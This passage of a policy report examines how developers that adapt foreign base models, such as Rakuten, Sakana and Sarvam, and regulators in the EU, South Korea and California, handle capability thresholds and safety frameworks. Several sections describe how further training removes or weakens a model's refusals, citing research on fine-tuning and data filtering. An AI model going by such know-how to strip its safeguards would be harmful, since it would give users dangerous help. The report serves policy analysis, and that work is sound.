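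Sakana AI's Namazu models are a second Japanese case, in which the company changed suppliers. Lautier's *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT* describes three versions, based on DeepSeek V3.1, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B. Sakana trained them further to suit Japanese users. According to Guancha's *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？* (2026), by November 2026 Sakana was offering a Namazu model based on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

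| Model | Base | What the developer added | Reported tests | Reported risks of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | DeepSeek-V3 | Japanese and English data | Japanese knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instructions | A general warning about all language models |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral Small 3.1 | Indian languages, reasoning, programming | Languages, mathematics, programming | None alongside its main results |
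| Namazu | DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.1, gpt-oss; later Kimi K2.6 | Japanese language and business customs, fewer political refusals | Reasoning, mathematics, programming, political refusals | Political bias |

The developers chose these tests to show that the new model is better in the local language and no worse at anything else. The results are also evidence that any dangerous abilities in the base model have survived. NVIDIA (2026) praises Swallow, a family of models from the Institute of Science Tokyo, for improving the underlying models' Japanese while preserving their English, mathematics and coding. Customers want this, but the developer inherits the base model's hacking skills along with its ability to write software.

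### How responsibility falls between the two developers

DeepSeek has published no safety framework, so it has made no public commitment to test whether DeepSeek-V3 could give a novice real help with a pathogen, or to withhold the model if it could. In a copy of DeepSeek's documentation, the model card's contents list covers evaluation results, installation and the licence but has no heading for safety. DeepSeek may have run private tests, but Rakuten couldn't rely on results it hadn't seen.

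Rakuten would then decide whether to use DeepSeek-V3. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Rakuten says it adopts only external models that meet its security requirements and runs general safety tests before release, but it doesn't specify the requirements. A security team would reasonably check for software flaws, data leaks and tampering, and could approve DeepSeek-V3 on those grounds without considering pathogen risks.

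Saito and Hirate (2025), in *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*, told a working group at Japan's communications ministry that Rakuten shared other companies' concern that a base model can carry hidden risks. They hoped that the ministry's planned guidelines and other government work would help reduce the risks that developers take on with open-source models. They also showed the group the filters that Rakuten uses in its own services to catch personal data, attempts to trick the model, and violent, sexual or hateful content.

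Those filters run on Rakuten's systems, so anyone who downloads Rakuten AI 3.0 gets the parameters without them and is advised to add safeguards. Rakuten says it develops its language models for research and is still considering which options to use in its services, according to Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026). The people who download the model are therefore the most likely to offer it to the public. Rakuten is asking them to make it safe, even though a small software company building a chatbot has less money and expertise for testing than Rakuten or DeepSeek.

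Sarvam-M also passed through NVIDIA, which hosted the model and told users that they were responsible for complying with the law. Each of these arrangements is normal in open-source software, where the author usually offers no guarantee and relies on users to report faults. But someone who gets useful help with a weapon from a model won't report it.

The result is different when the original developer has tested the model with later changes in mind, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, one of the Namazu bases. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then it did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. Sakana could reasonably rely on this test for a modest Japanese adaptation, since its own training was very unlikely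 to make the model more dangerous than OpenAI's deliberate attempt had.

When Sakana offered a Namazu model based on Kimi K2.6, it could no longer rely on OpenAI's test for that model. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, has not signed the Seoul commitments. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) suggests that some overseas frontier models may have fewer guardrails than American ones, but gives no measurement. Sakana would need safety evidence from Moonshot, an outside tester or its own staff. A written policy would have forced it to look for such evidence whenever it changed the base model.

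### Safeguards after further training

Unlike filters, a model's refusals travel with its parameters, but further training can change them.

Sakana did so on purpose. According to Lautier, DeepSeek's model refused 72% of a set of politically sensitive questions, and Sakana's training cut that rate to almost zero. Scores on ordinary benchmarks held steady. Most people outside China would regard this as an improvement, and it isn't direct evidence about weapons, since a developer can remove political refusals while keeping others. But it does show that a company adapting a model can, with little loss of ability, remove a behaviour that the original developer trained into it.

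Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama 2 chat model on a public collection of instructions and answers that was meant to be harmless. On a test of 330 harmful requests in eleven categories, the share it answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The model is old and much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, so the figures may not carry over. But a company that trains a chat model on Japanese instructions is doing much the same thing, and it can check for the problem by asking the same harmful questions before and after training.

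Some safeguards last longer, such as filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text about dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. They then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after the main training, and their unrelated abilities didn't suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation.

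Only the original developer can filter training data before the main training. If DeepSeek didn't, Rakuten can't easily make up for it later. But Rakuten can test, in Japanese, whether its own training weakened any refusals. DeepSeek had no particular reason to test in Japanese, and it couldn't have tested Rakuten's model, which didn't exist yet.

The marginal-risk argument therefore gives a company that adapts a model good reason to leave the expensive biology trials to the original developer. It doesn't justify skipping safety tests altogether, because it covers only the abilities that the adapted model shares with its base. Sarvam reported a 17.6% gain in programming, an ability related to hacking, so it couldn't have relied on Mistral's tests to cover that improvement, even if Mistral had published any.

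### When an adapter becomes the provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, so regulators have to settle which company that is when one company modifies another's model. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that the modifying company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. The Act can apply to developers outside the EU that put models on the EU market.

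Rakuten AI 3.0 is a good example because the DeepSeek-V3 technical report gives the amount of training data, 14.8 trillion tokens. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. For DeepSeek-V3 that comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

A third of this is about 1.1 × 10^24. Rakuten's version has the same number of active parameters, so Rakuten would have to train it on a third as many tokens, about 4.9 trillion, to reach the limit. It hasn't published how many it used. If it used 100 billion, a generous amount for adapting a model to one language, the computation would be

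6 × 37 billion × 100 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 operations,

or 0.7% of the original. Rakuten would need nearly fifty times as much before the Commission treated it as the provider.

If a company can neither find out nor estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. For a model below the level that the Act presumes to carry systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Sarvam-M has about 24 billion parameters, so Sarvam would reach that limit after training on roughly 230 billion tokens. A company may therefore become responsible for a model much sooner if the original developer kept its figures secret, which gives it a reason to choose well-documented models. This is an odd way to divide responsibility, since the original developer decides whether to publish the figures.

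Even a company that crosses the limit has duties only for its modification, mainly documenting its changes and summarising the data it used. The duty to have a safety framework applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of that, and Rakuten's further training would barely change the total. So on the computation figures alone, the Act would not require either company to have a framework for this model.

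The one-third rule is easy to apply, and it spares a university that adapts a model for Estonian from the paperwork of a large laboratory. However, it is a poor measure of danger. Qi and colleagues changed a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of its original training computation, and Sakana probably also used far less than a third to remove political refusals. A safety rule could instead depend on whether the company had changed the model's refusals or improved a dangerous skill, but regulators would find that much harder to check than a count of operations.

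### Developers that train from scratch

Most companies outside the frontier that train their own models haven't published thresholds either, including Preferred Networks, Zhipu and MiniMax. This suggests that building on foreign models isn't the main reason for having none. Naver trains HyperCLOVA X itself, though it now combines its models with external ones, and it still dropped its promises about models in 2026.

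Companies that adapt foreign models can also publish thresholds. Before G42 published its framework, its subsidiary Inception had released both Arabic models that extend Meta's Llama 2 and models it trained itself. G42's presumption also suits adapted models. Comparing an adapted model with a cleared one is simple if the base is gpt-oss, but a company that builds on DeepSeek-V3 would have to find another cleared model for the comparison or do the testing itself.

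Under METR's template, Rakuten AI 3.0 would probably have to go through the intensive tests. In tests by rakuten-junliu, the version that served as the baseline for the compressed copy scored 85.27% on MMLU. That is almost level with GPT-4o, and METR wants companies to set their limits lower than GPT-4o's level. The limits apply to what a model can do, so a company isn't exempt because another developer did most of the training.

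Sarvam is the best test of whether building on foreign weights explains the lack of capability thresholds, because it has built on a Mistral model and has also trained its own. It has retired the first, Sarvam-M, and now directs users to Sarvam-105B, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M (Deprecated)*. Sarvam trained the newer model from scratch, so it no longer had a reason to rely on Mistral to deal with dangerous capabilities. It has signed the New Delhi commitments but has no known capability thresholds. It may still write some, but training its own model doesn't appear to have prompted it to.

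Dependence on a foreign base model probably matters more because it makes developers feel safe than because it gives them a reason to refuse a framework. A manager at a company that adapts models can believe that the company's models are weak, that its customers are harmless and that the foreign developer has done the tests. Each belief makes the others easier to hold, but a manager who stopped believing the third would still believe the other two.

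Sakana AI will soon face the same question with higher stakes. According to Guancha, it announced on 26 October 2026 that it was training its own series, Sawara, from scratch, and it plans to release the smaller version in spring 2027. The Japanese government is also considering Sakana's models for use by the armed forces. If Sakana releases Sawara with results from biology and hacking tests, and says what score would have stopped the release, that would suggest it had no thresholds before partly because it relied on other companies' models.

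## South Korea and the European Union: frameworks required by law above a compute threshold

Japanese law doesn't require Sakana to publish safety tests for Sawara. South Korea and the European Union have each set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a developer must manage severe risks even if it considers them speculative. If weak law is the main reason developers outside the frontier have no capability thresholds, some should adopt them under binding law. None is known to have done so yet, mostly because these developers appear to train their models with too little compute for the rules to apply.

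### What South Korea requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, which fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The law covers high-impact AI, high-performance AI, and transparency about generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

High-impact AI means services that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, gives recruitment and loan screening as examples, and the translation of the Act by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists the assessment of schoolchildren. A company that offers such a service needs a plan for protecting users, a way for a person to intervene, and records of its safety measures, according to the American law firm Cooley (2026). These duties depend on what the service is for,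 so a company that uses a weak model to rank job applicants has more of them than one that uses a strong model to write advertisements, even if the strong model could also help someone make a pathogen.

South Korea's duties for high-performance AI depend on training computation. Five days after the decree took effect, Cooley still gave the threshold as 10^26 FLOP, a figure it took from the science ministry's notice of the decree. A company whose system exceeds the threshold may have to set up a risk-management plan and user-protection measures for the system's whole life cycle, and report on them. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* traces these duties to Article 32 and notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact.

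The requirements Cooley describes do not include naming a capability threshold or a condition for halting. A developer could probably comply with a careful plan that does not specify which capability would make it stop.

South Korea's fines go up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for breaches such as ignoring the minister's order to stop or correct something, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company that can pay for 10^26 operations would hardly notice such a fine, so the order matters more. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* describes the ministry's aim as "minimum necessary regulation" and reports a guidance period before any fines. Officials nevertheless presented the safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, according to Jie. The officials' claim is doubtful because the EU's duties for the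 largest models had applied since August 2025.

### Whether any Korean model reaches 10^26

Naver's HyperCLOVA X Seed Think has 32 billion parameters. The approximation that gave DeepSeek-V3's computation, six operations per active parameter per token, also shows how much text a developer would need to reach either threshold:

tokens needed = threshold ÷ (6 × active parameters).

| Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 (EU) | Tokens to reach 10^26 (South Korea) |
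|---|---|---|
| 32 billion (Naver's model) | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| 37 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 170 trillion |
| 300 billion | 5.6 trillion | 56 trillion |

DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If Naver had used twice as many, training its model would have taken about 5.7 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the Korean threshold. Reasoning training adds to the total, but it would have to increase it seventeenfold to reach the threshold. LG, Upstage and Motif Technologies had models within six points of Naver's on the Intelligence Index in December 2025, and it is hard to see why any of them would have used thirty times DeepSeek's computation to reach those scores. Almost certainly, no Korean developer had a high-performance model when the Act took effect.

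That could change quickly. Suppose a processor of the kind developers used in 2024 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. A company with 10,000 of them would need about 29 days to reach the European threshold and 290 days to reach the Korean one. The gigawatt "AI factory" that Naver and Nvidia plan could power perhaps half a million such processors at two kilowatts each, including cooling. If Naver devoted a site of that size to training a single model, it could pass the Korean threshold of 10^26 operations in under a week, and would then have to give the ministry a risk-management plan for that model.

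### What the European Union requires

The EU regulates general-purpose AI models at two levels. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. These requirements do not include testing for dangerous capabilities.

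The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, which in the Act means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not have systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it does.

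The Act doesn't explain in any detail how to do this, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a voluntary code. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, and companies that don't sign have to show this in some other way. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a capability-threshold framework than anything in Korean law.

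A company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and signed the code must adopt a framework that sorts each severe risk into tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The company must be able to measure whether a model has reached each tier, and must include at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Before release, it must give the AI Office a report on the model that includes its evaluation results.

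A company that signs the EU's code of practice can't leave out risks it finds far-fetched. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code, signatories must address four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Cohere's framework, which sets aside catastrophic capabilities, wouldn't meet this requirement.

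Two things help a developer that has only just crossed the threshold. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators, but not for a model that it can show to be about as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. This exemption is close to G42's presumption. METR (2025) has also drafted an example framework from the code, including sections on incident response, record-keeping and the events that should trigger a reassessment.

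The main weakness is secrecy. The AI Office gets the whole framework, but the company only has to publish a summary, and only where that helps address the risks. Outsiders could compare xAI's draft framework with its final one because both were public, but they may never see a framework written only for the AI Office.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that would be €60 million.

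The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. One group concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. If a reply isn't sufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

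The EU AI Office's first letter to a smaller developer is therefore likely to be about copyright. That may be a fair use of the Office's time, but it won't prompt the company to check whether its model can help with a pathogen.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large penalties in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. The AI Office also relies on employees and contractors, who can report a developer anonymously, and on companies that build products on somebody else's general-purpose model, which can file a formal complaint about the model's developer. The anonymous reports partly make up for the secrecy of the frameworks. The public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of these developers.

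### Who signed the code

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that on 1 August 2025 the European Commission named the first 26 companies to sign its code of practice. In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter.

No developer known to be Japanese, Indian or Korean is on the code's list of signatories. Naver, G42, Magic, NVIDIA and all the Chinese developers are absent. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign, but it still has to obey the Act. Not signing is weak evidence of a developer's view of severe risk, because the code is mainly useful to companies that offer a general-purpose model in Europe. A start-up in Bengaluru with customers only in India, for example, does not have to show that it complies with the Act.

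More surprisingly, Cohere and IBM signed the code, which would require them to define capability tiers, including one for pathogens, as soon as they had a model with systemic risk. Six months earlier, in February 2025, both had responded to the Seoul commitments with documents that named no dangerous capability. Their signing weakens the idea that Cohere rejects thresholds on principle. It may expect to stay below the 10^25 compute threshold, in which case it would not have to define the tiers.

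### Mistral

Mistral had published no framework by June 2026, though it should be the easiest company outside the three leading laboratories to get one from. It is headquartered in Paris, under the strictest of these laws. It accepted the invitation in Seoul and was among the first to sign the European code. It also trains its own models and offers them to the public. The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked it last of nine companies, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3.

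In its published documentation, Mistral classifies Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model" under the AI Act, with no mention of systemic risk. It gives the same label to its Medium models, including Medium 3.5 of April 2026. If those labels are right, the safety chapter doesn't apply to any of these models, and Mistral has probably not had to send the AI Office a framework for them. Outsiders can't easily check the labels because the pages that list them give no figure for training computation.

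Mistral could keep its commitment under the EU code without a framework, because only companies with a systemic-risk model need one under the code. It still broke its Seoul commitment, since every signatory there had promised a framework.

Mistral told AFP that the ranking penalises open-weight models, because the companies that use them decide how to configure them and can build whatever safety controls they need (*Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*). It added that it complies with the AI Act. AFP pointed out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish open-weight models, and all three ranked above Mistral. Mistral's argument also applies only to customers who want safety controls. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that he had expected more of Mistral, which had not even answered the institute's questionnaire despite many approaches.

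Mistral didn't write a framework voluntarily, probably because its leaders tend to play down frontier risk. The law hasn't led it to write one either, because it is exempt by its own estimate of its models.

### California's narrower rule

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds a revenue test to the compute threshold. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have to publish a safety framework. A start-up such as Magic could train a frontier model and not have to publish a framework until its revenue passed that level. It would have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when it releases the model. The Future of Life Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as other state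 laws that are in force or soon will be.

| | South Korea | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue above $500 million for the framework duty |
| Main duty | Risk-management plan, user protection, reporting | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Capability thresholds | Not named | Required of those who follow the code | The framework must explain them |
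| Largest fine | 30 million won | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation |

A Korean company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations under the Korean safety rule or in California. If it offered the model in Europe, it would have to evaluate the model for all four of the code's default risks.

### Whether high thresholds discourage everyone else

A law that requires some companies to have a framework also implies that the others don't need one. Before these laws, a developer behind the frontier had to give its own reason for having no framework. Now it can say, as Mistral did, that it complies with the law. Consistent with this, Naver cited the AI Basic Act when it dropped most of its promises about models. The Future of Life Institute's panel criticized Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for similarly deferring to Chinese government guidance, which it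 called "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI.

But most of the companies below the thresholds had no framework before the laws either, so the laws can't have led them to drop one. Naver is the only developer known to have dropped such promises soon after a law exempted its models, and it might well have done so anyway.

Defenders of high thresholds reply that regulatory burdens should be proportionate to risk. The experts who drafted the European safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute. Meeting its requirements for outside evaluation, security and reporting would take up much of a small company's staff time, which is rarely justified for a model less capable than free alternatives. The Korean ministry likewise said that its draft decree should balance global rules against "the realities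 of Korea's AI industry", in the words of the legal publisher Chambers.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that even the Korean rule is badly aimed. ITIF, an American think tank generally wary of technology regulation, calls compute thresholds "blunt" and wants the state to oversee how AI performs instead of demanding process-heavy reports. It objects to the burden on companies. But a regulator who took the advice literally would have to test what models can do. For severe risks, that leads back to capability thresholds, which could apply to a small developer as easily as to a large one.

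The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a duty for smaller developers could be very light. Europe already has a lower threshold at 10^23 operations, with paperwork on data and copyright. The Commission could ask companies at that threshold to run a few public biology and hacking tests and report the scores, as in the first stage of METR's template. This would cost little and give a company such as Mistral scores to cite when it says its models are safe.

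### When capability gets cheaper

Lawmakers had good reasons to base the threshold on computation. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can plan. Unlike a benchmark score, the figure doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to get the best out of the model. Reaching the threshold is also expensive enough that it is unlikely to happen by accident, so a university with a few hundred processors can ignore the rules.

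Developers can train more capable models with the same amount of computation every year. Suppose that better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.3 × 10^24, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, in a little over three. A developer would then be below both thresholds with a model as capable as one that the Korean ministry had regulated. METR's template avoids this problem by counting effective compute, which rises when algorithms improve, but a regulator would find that harder to verify than a raw count of operations.

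Training computation barely reflects some abilities. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, using only a fraction of the computation the large one needed. After training, when computation is no longer counted, users can let a reasoning model think for longer, or run it many times and keep the best attempt. A small model trained on specialised biological data may also be dangerous. Sakana's Fugu mostly uses other companies' models, so the computation Sakana used to train it is a poor measure of what the combination can do.

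Compute thresholds also err by covering models that are no longer near the frontier. A model trained with 10^25 operations was among the best in the world in 2023 but would be unremarkable in 2026, and its developer would still have to notify the AI Office. The experts who drafted the European chapter warned that 10^25 may no longer be the right figure.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A law meant to cover only the most advanced models should raise the threshold as leading developers use more compute, which would keep the number of regulated companies small. A law meant to cover any model that could help a novice with a pathogen should lower it, because models need less compute over time to reach that ability. The EU AI Act tries to cover the most advanced models with a fixed threshold and relies on the Commission's power to designate smaller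 models that pose such risks. To use that power well, the AI Office would need evidence about what those smaller models can do, and no rule requires their developers to collect it.
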